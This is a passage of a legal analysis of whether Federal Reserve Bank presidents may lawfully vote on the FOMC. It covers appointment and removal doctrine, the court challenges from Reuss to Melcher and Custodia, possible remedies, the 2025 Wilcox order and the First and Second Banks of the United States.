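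The comparison may fail because section 11(f) only requires the Board to communicate the cause of a removal. The Court also tied its reading in Cook to the Fed's unique history and role. That reasoning could help the presidents, because they take part in monetary policy, or hurt them, because the case was only about governors.

### Does the Board's approval count as an appointment?

If the presidents are inferior officers, Congress may let the head of a department appoint them. In Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010), the Supreme Court held that the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission together head a department. The same reasoning covers the seven-member Federal Reserve Board, which answers to no one in the executive branch except the President.

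However, a Reserve Bank's directors choose its president, and the Board only approves their choice. The Office of Legal Counsel finds that approval sufficient, relying on United States v. Hartwell (1868). In that case, an assistant treasurer had picked a clerk with the Treasury Secretary's approval, and the Supreme Court held that the head of the department had appointed the clerk. The Court later cited Hartwell favorably in Free Enterprise Fund.

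Conti-Brown objects that approving is different from appointing. The Senate can reject a President's nominees until it gets one it likes, but nobody says the Senate appoints the Treasury Secretary. The order also matters, because whoever chooses first decides which candidates the other side sees.

The comparison with the Senate holds only in part. If the Atlanta Fed's directors proposed three candidates whom the Board disliked, the Board could reject all three and wait for a fourth, as the Senate can. But the Senate cannot dismiss a President for sending it bad nominees, while the Board appoints the Class C directors and, on the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of section 11(f), can dismiss any director at will.

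Hartwell is also an imperfect match because the assistant treasurer worked for the Treasury Secretary, whereas member banks elect the Class B directors. The Office of Legal Counsel admits that "different questions would arise" if the Board had to choose from a list drawn up by people it did not control. It answers that the Board does control the directors, but this argument again depends on section 11(f). If the Board needed a good reason to remove a director, it could not dismiss Class B directors just for proposing candidates it disliked.

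H.R. 6741 would have been a harder case for this argument, because member banks would have elected six of the nine directors who chose a president, instead of three of the six who do so now. The Office of Legal Counsel thought this made no legal difference, because the Board could also dismiss the Class A directors.

Hemel says the case law is too sparse for certainty, while Tarullo finds the Office of Legal Counsel's argument sound. This part of the defense is fairly strong because, even if the Board cannot freely dismiss directors, nobody becomes a Reserve Bank president without its consent.

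### From bank president to FOMC member

The Board approves the appointment of each Reserve Bank president, but the Banks' directors hold annual elections to choose which presidents vote on the FOMC. The Constitution does not let those directors appoint federal officers, so the presidents' votes are valid only if their appointment to run a Bank also covers their work on the committee.

The rule for such cases comes from Shoemaker v. United States (1893). Congress had set up a commission to create Rock Creek Park in Washington and gave seats on it to two sitting officials, the Army's chief of engineers and the engineer commissioner of the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court held that the two officials did not need new appointments because planning a park was "germane", or closely related, to the work they already did.

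In Weiss v. United States (1994), the Court applied the same test to military officers who became military judges, and held that their original appointments as officers were enough. Scalia agreed with the result and explained that without the test, Congress could let the wrong people fill an important office by calling it an extra duty of someone's existing job.

Since 1935, the law has linked the job of managing a Reserve Bank to that of setting national interest rates. Only presidents and first vice presidents can hold the Reserve Banks' seats on the FOMC, so the directors must choose from twenty-four people, all of whom the Board has approved. When the Board considers a candidate for the Atlanta Fed, for example, it knows that the Bank is due to vote in 2027. This link counts against an argument a challenger could make, that the two jobs have little to do with each other because a bank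 president oversees staff, loans and payments, while the FOMC only makes policy.

The Office of Legal Counsel says the question would be different if Congress were only now making presidents eligible for the FOMC, because nobody who approved the sitting presidents would have considered whether they were fit to set interest rates. That might have been a problem in 1935, when Congress made the change, but every current president took office long afterward.

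H.R. 6741 would have made this part of the argument easier. It would have given each Reserve Bank its own seat, so directors would no longer have chosen among the presidents of different Banks. The powers it would have added, over emergency lending and interest on reserves, were also close to the committee's existing work. Tarullo agrees that the appointment carries over, and this is probably the safest part of the defense.

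### Two layers of protection

The last question is about removal. In Free Enterprise Fund, the Supreme Court considered the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies. The SEC's commissioners could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for cause too. If a board member did a bad job and the SEC refused to act, the President could not dismiss the member, and could not dismiss the commissioners without cause.

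The Court held that this double layer of protection from removal left the President with too little control. It struck down the accounting board members' protection and left the SEC commissioners' in place. The SEC could then dismiss the board's members at will, and the board kept working.

The FOMC has the same problem if section 11(f) lets the Board remove a Reserve Bank president only for cause. The President needs cause to remove a governor, and the governors would need cause to remove a Reserve Bank president.

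Conti-Brown thinks the law creates two layers of removal protection. The Board must put its cause for removing a Reserve Bank president in writing, while the President does not have to do so for a governor, so Congress seems to have made Reserve Bank presidents harder to remove than governors. Hemel replies that any reason will do as long as the Board states it. On that reading, there is only one layer, and the arrangement is almost the same as the one the Court left in place in Free Enterprise Fund.

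Hemel and the Office of Legal Counsel add that courts should prefer a reasonable reading that keeps a law constitutional. Conti-Brown is less sure the Supreme Court would do this, because it did the reverse in Free Enterprise Fund. The law has no provision protecting SEC commissioners from removal, but the Court accepted the parties' assumption that they were protected, which helped create the constitutional problem.

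The reading of section 11(f) that best protects Reserve Bank presidents' votes from constitutional challenge also makes the presidents easy to dismiss, which worries Wilcox. A president who sued to keep the job would have to argue that the section requires a good reason for dismissal. If the president won that argument, challengers would have a strong case that the protection against dismissal is unconstitutional.

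#### What Cook and Slaughter change

The governors' own protection from removal is now stronger. Bamzai and Nielson had argued that "for cause" might let the President dismiss a governor for disobeying a policy instruction. If so, the governors' protection would hardly have limited the President, and the Reserve Bank presidents' protection, a second layer beneath it, would have mattered less. In Cook the Supreme Court declined to define "cause" fully, but it required a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It is now much harder to defend the Reserve Bank presidents' protection by arguing that the governors have little of their own.

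Slaughter probably ends the outer layer of removal protection at most other commissions. If the President can now dismiss SEC commissioners at will, for example, any protection for the officials under them would be the only layer. The Fed kept its outer layer, so it is now one of the few places where the two-layer problem in Free Enterprise Fund can still arise.

Even a single layer of protection from removal may now be in doubt for some inferior officers. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the two rulings, Slaughter does not directly address inferior officers but makes it possible to argue that the President may remove them too. If courts accept that argument, they would have another reason to read section 11(f) as giving the Reserve Bank presidents no protection.

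The history in Cook could support the opposite conclusion. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the majority opinion, the First Bank's directors answered only to its private stockholders. If that history justifies protecting the governors from removal, it might also justify protecting the Reserve Bank presidents, who are chosen more like the First Bank's directors than the governors are. The Court could then accept two layers of protection for monetary policy, even though it does not accept them for auditing.

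That would extend Cook well beyond what the Court decided. The majority in Cook was also narrow. Mueller (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* that the Court split 5 to 4 in Cook and 6 to 3 in Slaughter. A lawyer defending protection for the presidents would need to keep all five justices in the Cook majority, unless one of the dissenters changed sides.

#### The directors' power to dismiss

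A Reserve Bank's directors can also dismiss its president "at pleasure", but the Board does not need them to act, because section 11(f) lets it remove a Reserve Bank's officers directly. Conti-Brown's Law & Liberty essay instead treats the directors' power as part of a long chain of removal, in which the President of the United States must go through the Board and the Board must go through the directors.

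The Office of Legal Counsel believes Congress cannot let a Reserve Bank's directors dismiss a federal officer on their own, because the directors may not be part of the federal government. If the Dallas Fed's directors dismissed their president in the middle of a year on the FOMC, private bankers would have helped to remove a federal policymaker. The office therefore reads the law as requiring the Board's approval for such a dismissal.

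Tarullo questions whether this was necessary. The main precedent involved a law that stopped the President from removing a postmaster without the Senate's consent, whereas the directors' power to dismiss does not stop the Board from removing anyone. Tarullo also thinks the Board could in effect reverse a dismissal by replacing the directors responsible. The presidents therefore seem unlikely to lose their votes because of this part of the law.

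If a court found the two layers of removal protection unconstitutional, Conti-Brown expects it would strike down the presidents' protection and leave the governors' in place, as the Supreme Court did with the accounting board. The presidents would keep their votes, but the Board of Governors could remove them at will. Hemel's reading of section 11(f) leads to the same result without striking down any provision.

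## The lawsuits and what a ruling against the FOMC would change

Five sets of plaintiffs challenged the Reserve Bank presidents' votes in court between the 1960s and the 1980s. Only one judge decided whether the votes were lawful, and an appeals court then vacated that opinion, so it does not count as precedent.

The main obstacle to these lawsuits is standing. A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has a specific injury, the challenged conduct caused it, and a ruling could remedy it. A homebuyer who pays more for a mortgage after the FOMC votes to raise rates, for example, would have to show that a lawfully appointed committee would have voted differently, which is close to impossible.

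A Montana court dismissed the earliest of the five suits, Bryan v. FOMC, in 1964, according to a Federal Reserve memo. The other four reached the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Case | Plaintiff | Injury claimed | Why the appeals court dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuss v. Balles (1978) | Representative Henry Reuss | Loss of congressional powers, and risk to his bonds | No standing |
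| Riegle v. FOMC (1981) | Senator Donald Riegle | Loss of his vote on confirming the five presidents | He had standing but could ask Congress to change the law |
| Committee for Monetary Reform v. Board of Governors (1985) | About 900 businesses, associations and individuals | Losses from high interest rates and unstable money | No standing |
| Melcher v. FOMC (1987) | Senator John Melcher | The same as Riegle's | The same as in Riegle |

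### How the courts avoided the question

In April 1976 the House Banking Committee rejected a proposal by Reuss, its chairman, to have the U.S. President nominate the Reserve Bank members of the FOMC. He sued two months later. Suing as a congressman, he argued that the FOMC had taken over Congress's power to regulate money. Judge Tamm replied in *Reuss v. Balles* (1978) that new appointments would not give that power back to Reuss, because the FOMC would still have it.

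Reuss also owned more than $20,000 in bonds. He argued that a rate increase would reduce their market value and that a rate cut would reduce what he could earn when he reinvested the money. This argument was weak because a properly appointed committee would also raise and cut rates.

Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented. In Buckley, the Supreme Court had let candidates challenge the makeup of the Federal Election Commission without proving that a lawful commission would have treated them better. Wright thought a bondholder should be able to challenge the FOMC's makeup on the same terms. The majority answered that the election commission would rule on the candidates' own rights, while the FOMC did not rule on Reuss's.

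Riegle had a stronger claim of injury, because senators vote on the appointment of principal officers and he had been given no vote on the five Reserve Bank presidents on the FOMC. In *Riegle v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1981), Judge Robb accepted that Riegle had standing but dismissed the suit under "equitable discretion", the principle that a court should not give a legislator what he could get by persuading his colleagues to change a law. A bill that Reuss introduced in 1980 to take away the presidents' votes had died in committee. Robb added that a private plaintiff, such as a pension fund or a large investor, could probably bring the same case.

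The courts had dismissed a senator's suit partly because investors could sue. Investors did so in June 1983, according to the Federal Reserve's *Lawsuit challenging the constitutionality of the laws*. In *Committee for Monetary Reform v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*, Judge Edwards wrote that they lacked standing because they could not show that a different way of appointing the committee would have produced different interest rates.

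### Judge Greene's decision in Melcher

Senator Melcher's suit came before Judge Greene, who pointed out in *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1986) that the two precedents together would prevent anyone from challenging the law in court. He let the case go ahead in June 1986 and ruled on the merits in September.

Greene rejected the defense the Justice Department relies on today, that the presidents are inferior officers whom the Board appoints. He thought calling anyone on such a powerful committee inferior distorted the language. The Reserve Banks choose the presidents, and the presidents vote as the governors' equals. Greene also read section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve Act as letting the Board remove Reserve Bank officers for misconduct, but not over a policy disagreement.

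The votes could therefore be upheld only if the presidents were private people and Congress was free to give private people a share in monetary policy. Greene held that Congress was free to do so. He reasoned that the Appointments Clause governs how the government selects public officers and contains nothing about private people who exercise public power. In Buckley and a similar case from 1986, Congress had tried to increase its own power at the President's expense, whereas here it had given power to people who answered to neither Congress nor the President.

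Greene also relied on history. Private stockholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, and Congress rejected a proposal to require that the Bank's president be one of the five directors the U.S. President appointed. Private Reserve Banks had also traded government securities for years before 1935 without direct federal control. Greene concluded that Congress may leave some of its constitutional powers unused, including the power to influence the money supply, or delegate them to private people.

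Greene kept the ruling narrow. Some powers, such as conducting foreign affairs or raising an army, might be too governmental to delegate, and a court might rule differently on a power with no history of private involvement. Greene also did not decide whether Congress could give private people "the decisive voice" in monetary policy. He noted that seven of the FOMC's twelve members were government officials, but less than two years later, the Reserve Bank presidents decided the June 1988 vote.

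Greene's reasoning is weak where it relies on an 1888 case for the rule that people are not officers unless the President, a court or a department head appointed them. Under that rule, Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by letting a private group fill a powerful post, and only the separate limits on delegation could prevent it. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected his conclusion in 2019 because the Reserve Bank presidents carry out permanent federal functions when they sit on the FOMC.

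The Justice Department has also changed its position. In 1986 it argued that Buckley applies only to people who enforce laws, make rules or decide cases, according to *FOMC v. Melcher* (1986), a memo by Fed lawyers Bradfield, Ashton and Siciliano. By 2019 the department was citing the FOMC's power to make binding rules as evidence that its members are officers.

Greene's defense and the Justice Department's are hard to combine. Greene treated the presidents as independent of the Board, so he could not call them inferior officers. The Justice Department argues that they are lawful officers because the Board can dismiss them at will. A court that accepted half of each defense, holding that the presidents are officers but that the Board cannot dismiss them over policy, would probably have to rule against the FOMC.

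Melcher appealed, and the appeals court kept the dismissal but vacated Greene's opinion. In *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1987), Judge Starr wrote that a senator who could ask Congress to change the law could not get that change from a court, even if nobody else could sue. Edwards, who had also sat on the Riegle case, wrote that he was no longer sure equitable discretion was a sound basis for deciding constitutional cases. His colleagues shared his concern, but they had to follow the precedent.

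Melcher asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to a Federal Reserve memo, the government answered that his real dispute was with his fellow senators. The Court declined to hear the case.

### Who could sue now

Members of Congress have even less chance today. In Raines v. Byrd (1997), the Supreme Court held that six legislators who had voted against the line-item veto could not challenge it in court. Investors still face the problem that defeated them in 1985. Tarullo writes in *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* that the Court's strict approach to standing could well keep the dispute over the Reserve Bank presidents out of court.

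If the Board dismissed a Reserve Bank president, losing the job would be a direct injury, and a suit over section 11(f) could bring the constitutional question into court. Tamm mentioned another route, the writ of quo warranto, an old procedure for making people prove their right to an office. Government lawyers normally bring such cases, so an administration that wanted to remove the presidents' votes might not need a private plaintiff. The administration would first have to abandon the Justice Department's 2019 opinion.

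#### Custodia Bank

A company that a Reserve Bank has turned away also has a direct injury. Custodia Bank, which Wyoming chartered to serve digital asset companies, applied to the Kansas City Fed in October 2020 for a master account, which is a payment account at a Reserve Bank. The Kansas City Fed told Custodia three months later that it was eligible and that its application had "no showstoppers", but rejected the application more than two years after receiving it.

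Custodia relied mainly on the Monetary Control Act of 1980, under which the services on the Fed's price list "shall be available" to nonmember banks. In October 2025 a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wyoming and nearby states, ruled for the Fed. According to Meinert, the majority read the words as opening the services to nonmember banks as a class, without guaranteeing each one an account. The American Bankers Association, which had fought the government over the Reserve Bank dividend, sided with the Fed.

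The trial court ruled in 2022 that a Reserve Bank president was an inferior officer. Custodia then left its Appointments Clause claim out of its opening brief to the Tenth Circuit, so the judges treated the claim as waived and never fully considered it.

Judge Timothy Tymkovich raised the issue anyway, dissenting in March 2026 when the full court refused to rehear the case. Only three of the ten participating judges favored rehearing. In his dissent, printed with the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026), he argued that an unreviewable power to refuse accounts would probably make Reserve Bank presidents officers of the United States, and he did not think their selection process satisfied the Constitution. To avoid that problem, he read the 1980 Act as giving Reserve Banks no such power, so that their presidents would not be officers.

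That solution works only for payment accounts. The presidents who sit on the FOMC would still vote on interest rates, and the Justice Department considers those votes enough to make them officers.

In July, Custodia asked the Supreme Court to review its case in light of Cook and Slaughter, according to Campbell's *Custodia asks Supreme Court to rule on Fed master account* (2026). But the question it asked the Court to decide was about the Monetary Control Act. On November 16, the Court declined to hear the case, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). Declining to hear a case does not mean the Court endorses the lower court's ruling.

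Another bank could bring the constitutional claim and keep pressing it on appeal. If the bank won on the ground that the Board's approval is not a valid appointment, the ruling would also threaten the FOMC, because the Justice Department argues that a Reserve Bank president's appointment to run the bank carries over to the committee.

### What a court could order

Days before the argument in front of Greene, the Fed's lawyers Bradfield, Oltman and Ashton wrote a memo, *Melcher litigation* (1986), on what might happen if the Fed lost. When part of a law is unconstitutional, a court asks whether Congress would have wanted the rest without it. They found that the two chambers of 1935 would have answered differently. The House would have left the Board in sole control, while the Senate apparently would not have wanted a binding committee without seats for the Reserve Banks.

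The table takes a proposal that three governors and all five voting presidents support and four governors oppose.

| Arrangement | Result | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Passes 8 to 4 | No change |
| The presidents lose their votes | Fails 4 to 3 | The Board |
| The committee can only advise | Passes 8 to 4, but a Reserve Bank can ignore it | The Reserve Banks, unless the Board writes strict rules |
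| The Board appoints the presidents | Passes 8 to 4 until the Board appoints new presidents | The Board |
| The U.S. President nominates them | Passes 8 to 4 until new presidents take office | The White House and the Senate |

#### Taking away the votes

Melcher asked the court to stop the Reserve Bank presidents from voting but let them attend as advisers. This is the simplest remedy, and Tamm had assumed in Reuss's case that the committee could continue with seven members. It also matches the House's 1935 plan. With only governors voting, four of them could set interest rates, so a U.S. President who appointed four willing governors would no longer need any support from the regions. The committee would have to rewrite its quorum rule, which requires a member from a Reserve Bank.

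If a court followed the Senate's view instead, it could strike down every provision on the FOMC. Each Reserve Bank could then trade for itself under the Board's regulations, much as they did in the 1920s. Or the court could keep all twelve members and make their decisions advisory, which would resemble the system of 1933. Bradfield and colleagues warned that under either ruling, nobody would have central authority over open market policy until the Board wrote new rules.

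Tarullo thinks the Supreme Court might avoid ruling against the FOMC partly because such a ruling could disrupt monetary policy. That risk is probably smaller than it was in 1986, when the Fed did not pay interest on reserves. The Board can now use the rate it pays on reserves to steer market rates without the FOMC.

#### Changing who appoints the presidents

If the Board appointed the Reserve Bank presidents directly, the committee would keep its twelve votes. This change would probably take an act of Congress, because the law gives the choice to the Reserve Banks' directors. A majority of four governors, who can now only veto presidents, could then gradually fill the presidents' five voting seats with people who agreed with them. The regions would no longer have a say in who held their Banks' seats.

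If a court held that the Reserve Bank presidents are principal officers, the U.S. President would have to nominate them and the Senate would have to confirm them, as Reuss proposed in 1976. All twelve FOMC votes would then belong to the U.S. President's nominees, though senators might insist on candidates from the districts.

#### Ratifying past decisions

A ruling would also raise doubts about decades of interest rate decisions. But nobody could realistically reverse the trades, and in Buckley the Supreme Court treated the election commission's past acts as valid even though its members' appointments were not. The governors could also vote to reapprove earlier decisions.

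In most cases, ratification by the governors would be a formality, because most governors usually vote with the majority. But the governors were tied in June 1988, so their votes alone could not have ratified that decision. Ratification would not change the future balance between Washington and the regions, and a court would still have to decide who may vote in future.

#### Leaving the repair to Congress

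A court could rule against the FOMC but delay the ruling's effect to give Congress time to act. The Supreme Court delayed its ruling this way in Buckley, and the Fed's lawyers expected a similar delay in Melcher, lasting from sixty days to more than a year. The presidents would presumably keep voting in the meantime.

Congress could then choose almost any balance, including more seats for the regions, as long as the appointments were valid. But if Congress could not agree, the court's order would take effect. If that order took away the Reserve Bank presidents' votes, a U.S. President who already had four allies on the Board would gain control of interest rates by vetoing any compromise and waiting for the deadline.

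## The 2025 Wilcox order and its three claims about the Fed

The Supreme Court's special treatment of the Fed began with one sentence in a case about two officials outside banking. Early in 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labor law in private companies, and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. (The economist David Wilcox, who studied the removal of Reserve Bank presidents, is a different person.) By law, the president could remove either official only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The administration admitted it had no such reason and argued that Congress could not require one.

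Trial judges in Washington ruled for both officials in March. On April 9, the government asked the Supreme Court to block the rulings, and Chief Justice John Roberts did so temporarily the same day, according to the docket in *No. 24A966* (2025). On May 22, less than a week after a federal appeals court heard argument in the dispute, the justices voted 6 to 3 to keep the rulings blocked until the appeals were over. Wilcox and Harris were out of their jobs in the meantime.

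The Supreme Court majority explained its decision in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) in two unsigned pages. It thought the government would probably show that both boards exercise considerable executive power. It also thought that letting a dismissed officer keep using that power would do more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed officer out of work for a while.

The Fed came up because Wilcox and Harris had warned that a ruling against them would endanger it too. Their protection from removal rested on Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision about the Federal Trade Commission, and so did the usual defense of the Fed governors' protection. If the President could ignore the precedent at the labor board, he could presumably ignore it at the Fed. A group of law professors told the Court that a ruling for the government would immediately put the Fed's independence in doubt. The danger did not seem remote.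 Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Shields Fed While Letting Trump Oust Officials* (2025) reports that Trump posted on April 17 that the termination of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, "cannot come fast enough", but told reporters five days later that he had no intention of firing him.

The majority summarized the officials' warning as a claim that the case would necessarily decide the fate of any for-cause protection for Fed governors "or other members" of the FOMC, and answered, "We disagree." The other members are the Reserve Bank presidents, so the reassurance extended to them too, though the Court may have been repeating the officials' phrase without much thought. The Court rejected only the claim about the case's effect and did not settle whether the presidents have for-cause protection at all, which is the question David Wilcox raised about section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve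 Act.

In its one sentence of explanation, the Court called the Fed "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and placed it in the "distinct historical tradition" of the First and Second Banks of the United States.

### How little the order decided

The stay was temporary, and the majority expressly left open whether the two boards fell within an exception to the President's removal power, because it wanted full briefing and argument first. Its remark about the Fed had even less legal force, because no one in the case had asked the Court to rule on a Fed governor's protection from removal.

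The remark also left open whether the Fed's protection is valid. The Court said only that a decision about the labor board would not invalidate it. Howe's *The Supreme Court and whether the Fed is special* recounts how both sides used this gap in later cases. The government cited the order in the Federal Trade Commission case but argued that the Court had not yet decided whether a Fed exception existed. Lisa Cook's lawyers cited the same order as recognizing that the Fed's structure and quasi-private status set it apart.

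Interim orders still have practical effects. In Trump v. Boyle, two months later, the Court told lower courts to take such orders into account when they handle similar emergency requests. The Wilcox order may also have influenced the White House. When Trump tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025, he gave a cause, an allegation of mortgage fraud. Columbia law professor Lev Menand suggested in the school's *Fed Up With Central Bank Independence?* (2026) that the administration had read the order as a sign that dismissals without cause would not work at the Fed. Menand, who had signed a brief in Cook's case, inferred this from the sequence of events.

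Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought the case was easy under Humphrey's Executor, because only the Supreme Court could overrule that decision and it had not done so. Fourteen presidents had lived with limits on their power to remove officials since 1935, so she saw no emergency. She also objected that the majority had weighed the harm to two officials of losing their jobs, when it should have weighed the harm to the public of losing an independent board.

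Kagan was glad that the majority wanted to spare the Fed, but she thought it had no principled way to do so. In her view, the Fed's independence rests on the same foundation as the labor board's, which is largely Humphrey's Executor. By weakening that precedent, she argued, the majority created a problem for the Fed and then had to invent a "bespoke Federal Reserve exception" to solve it, without hearing oral argument. If the aim was to calm financial markets, she wrote, the Court could have denied the government's request.

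### Where the wording came from

The majority cited one source for its sentence about the Fed, a footnote in a 2020 decision about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator with a single director. Judges and government lawyers had been using similar language for several years.

| Date | Source | Words about the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, dissenting in a CFPB case | A "unique function" in monetary policy |
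| 2020 | Footnote 8 of the majority opinion in Seila Law | "even assuming" it has "a special historical status" |
| 2024 | Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in a case on the CFPB's funding | "a unique institution with a unique historical background" |
| April 2025 | The government's reply brief in Wilcox | "a distinct question with a unique historical pedigree" |
| May 2025 | The Wilcox order | "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" |

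Each of these cases was about an agency other than the Fed. Someone defending that agency had compared it to the Fed, and the writer was explaining why the comparison failed.

The footnote is especially weak support. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Kagan argued in dissent that Congress has long given financial regulators some independence. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the Second Bank and the Fed had a special historical status, but answered that the CFPB was "in an entirely different league". Five years later, Kagan complained that the Wilcox majority had turned "an assumption made to humor a dissent" into something like a holding.

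The government's brief was more careful than the order. Solicitor General Sauer (2025), in *Reply in Support of Application for Stay*, wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether a Fed exception existed, and that any such exception would be a historical anomaly and not a model for other agencies. This position made it easier for the justices to side with the government without seeming to endanger the Fed.

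The word "quasi-private" appears in neither the footnote nor the brief's discussion of the Fed. The Court applied it to "the Federal Reserve" as a whole, but earlier writers on central banking had used it for the regional Reserve Banks. Brookings (2015) referred to the "12 quasi-private Reserve Banks", and Hayes used the term the same way in his study of how the Banks choose their presidents.

### Unique as a system, ordinary as an agency

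In *The Supreme Court's Fed Carveout*, Menand finds three claims in the Court's sentence and rejects them all: that the Fed is unique, that it is quasi-private, and that it continues an old tradition. Against the claim of uniqueness, he argues that the Board of Governors is an ordinary multimember commission.

The Board looks much like other commissions, with presidential appointees who serve staggered terms and regulate an industry. Menand said on Columbia's podcast that there is no clean way to separate a bank regulator from a telecommunications regulator. The Board members' fourteen-year terms are unusually long, and the Board gets its money from the Reserve Banks instead of Congress. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is also funded by payments from banks, and nobody treats that as a constitutional distinction.

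The Federal Reserve System as a whole is harder to match, but the Federal Home Loan Banks probably come closest. They are eleven regional corporations that Congress designed in 1932 to lend to mortgage lenders. Their members own the stock and elect the directors, much as member banks do at a Reserve Bank. But the Federal Home Loan Banks have no vote at the federal agency that regulates them, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision the President has been able to dismiss that agency's director at will. By contrast, Congress labeled Amtrak and the board that oversees auditors private, but the government picks most or all of their leaders.

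None of these bodies has anything like the FOMC, where people chosen by the directors of private corporations vote on national policy as the equals of presidential appointees. The Reserve Bank presidents are the main reason "uniquely structured" is a fair description of the System. But Tarullo, in *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution*, ranks the status of the committee's nongovernmental members as the part of the Fed most vulnerable to challenge.

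Uniqueness is also an odd point in the Fed's favor, because in Seila Law the Court treated the novelty of the CFPB's structure as strong evidence that it was unconstitutional. An unusual structure helps the Fed only if something else justifies it. The law professor Vladeck objects in *153. Living by the Ipse Dixit* that the majority never explained why being "uniquely structured" or "quasi-private" should affect the President's power.

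### Which part of the Fed is quasi-private

The governors' jobs were the ones at risk in May 2025. Menand objects that the label "quasi-private" does not fit them, because the Federal Reserve Board is a government agency and a governor is no more private than a member of the National Labor Relations Board. The Federal Reserve Board has no stockholders, issues regulations under the same procedural law as other agencies, brings enforcement cases against banks and answers requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

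The Reserve Banks have private stockholders and mostly elected directors. In *Can a Footnote Save the Fed?*, the economist Eichengreen (2025) thinks they come closest to the Court's description. But he calls it a non sequitur to extend that description to the FOMC or to the System as a whole.

That criticism may be slightly too harsh as applied to the FOMC, whose members include both presidential appointees and representatives of private corporations. The Court could have meant that private participation makes monetary policy as a whole partly public and partly private. But this reading would justify protecting the governors only when they sit on the committee, because Reserve Bank presidents have no vote when the Board approves a bank merger or fines a bank.

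The "quasi-private" label therefore fits the Reserve Bank presidents, who do not need it for protection because the U.S. President has no direct power to dismiss them. The governors do face that risk, but the label does not fit them because their offices are entirely public.

### The First and Second Banks

Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, each for twenty years. Both held the government's deposits, issued banknotes and made ordinary commercial loans. The table compares them with the two main parts of today's Fed.

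| | First Bank (1791–1811) | Second Bank (1816–1836) | Reserve Banks | Board of Governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private investors, with one-fifth for the United States at the start | Private investors ($28 million) and the United States ($7 million) | Member banks | None, as a federal agency |
| Selection of directors or members | Stockholders elected all 25 directors | Stockholders elected 20 directors and the President appointed 5 | Member banks elect 6 directors and the Board appoints 3 | The President nominates 7 governors and the Senate confirms them |
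| Removal by the U.S. President | No | Only the 5 directors the President appointed | No, but the Board can remove officers and directors | Only for cause |
| Main powers | Commercial loans, banknotes, government deposits | The same | Loans to banks, payment accounts, trades for the FOMC, delegated examinations | Rules and penalties for banks, oversight of the Reserve Banks, 7 of 12 FOMC votes |

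The figures for the First Bank come from vLex's *Bank of the United States*, and those for the Second come from its charter, in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Charter der Second Bank of the United States, 1816*. The First Bank's charter, reprinted by Mount Vernon, allowed stockholders to remove a director.

#### How an early Bank could restrain credit

Neither Bank set an official interest rate, but each could influence how much other banks lent. This influence depended on gold and silver coin. State-chartered banks made loans by issuing their own paper notes, which they promised to exchange for coin. People paid their federal taxes partly in these notes, and the tax money went to the Bank of the United States.

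Suppose the Bank of the United States received $10,000 in notes issued by a Baltimore bank. It could hold the notes, which left the Baltimore bank free to keep lending, or present them for $10,000 in coin. A state bank that expected frequent demands for coin had to keep more in its vault and issue fewer notes. The Bank of the United States could therefore tighten credit by presenting notes quickly or loosen it by presenting them slowly.

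#### The case for continuity

Bamzai and Nielson think this resemblance is close enough to support independent monetary policy, but not the Fed's power to regulate private companies. Their historical claim is narrower than the Court's, which covered the whole Fed.

Menand himself made one of the fullest cases for continuity in *The Legality of Central Bank Independence in the United States* (2022). It begins with Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, who argued that a national bank should be under "a private not a public Direction". Hamilton expected a government short of money to abuse any bank it controlled, and trusted investors to be more careful because their own capital was at stake.

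The Supreme Court then upheld the Second Bank in McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), where nobody argued that its private directors violated the Appointments Clause. In Osborn v. Bank of the United States (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall called the Bank "a public corporation, created for public and national purposes" and explained that private management made its notes more trustworthy. When Congress needed a new national currency during the Civil War, it again left the issue of notes to banks whose stockholders chose the managers. Menand concluded in 2022 that if Congress could leave control of the money supply entirely to investors, it could surely choose the partial presidential control it adopted in 1913.

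The legal historian Christine Desan traces the idea back further, to legislatures that fought for control over creating money. When Parliament established the Bank of England in 1694, it wanted to keep that control from the Crown, because a king who could create money could pay for policies that Parliament had refused to fund. On this account, the Fed's independence protects Congress's power of the purse from the President.

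#### The case against continuity

Critics object to the comparison because of what the early Banks did and how they related to the President. Dinovelli, in *A Federal Reserve “Exception” to Myers?*, argues that neither Bank really conducted monetary policy. Notes had to be convertible into gold or silver, so the supply of metal limited the supply of money, while the modern Fed can create dollars without that limit. The charters capped the interest the Banks could charge and barred them from buying government debt. The Banks also did not reliably lend to other banks in a panic, which a central bank does today.

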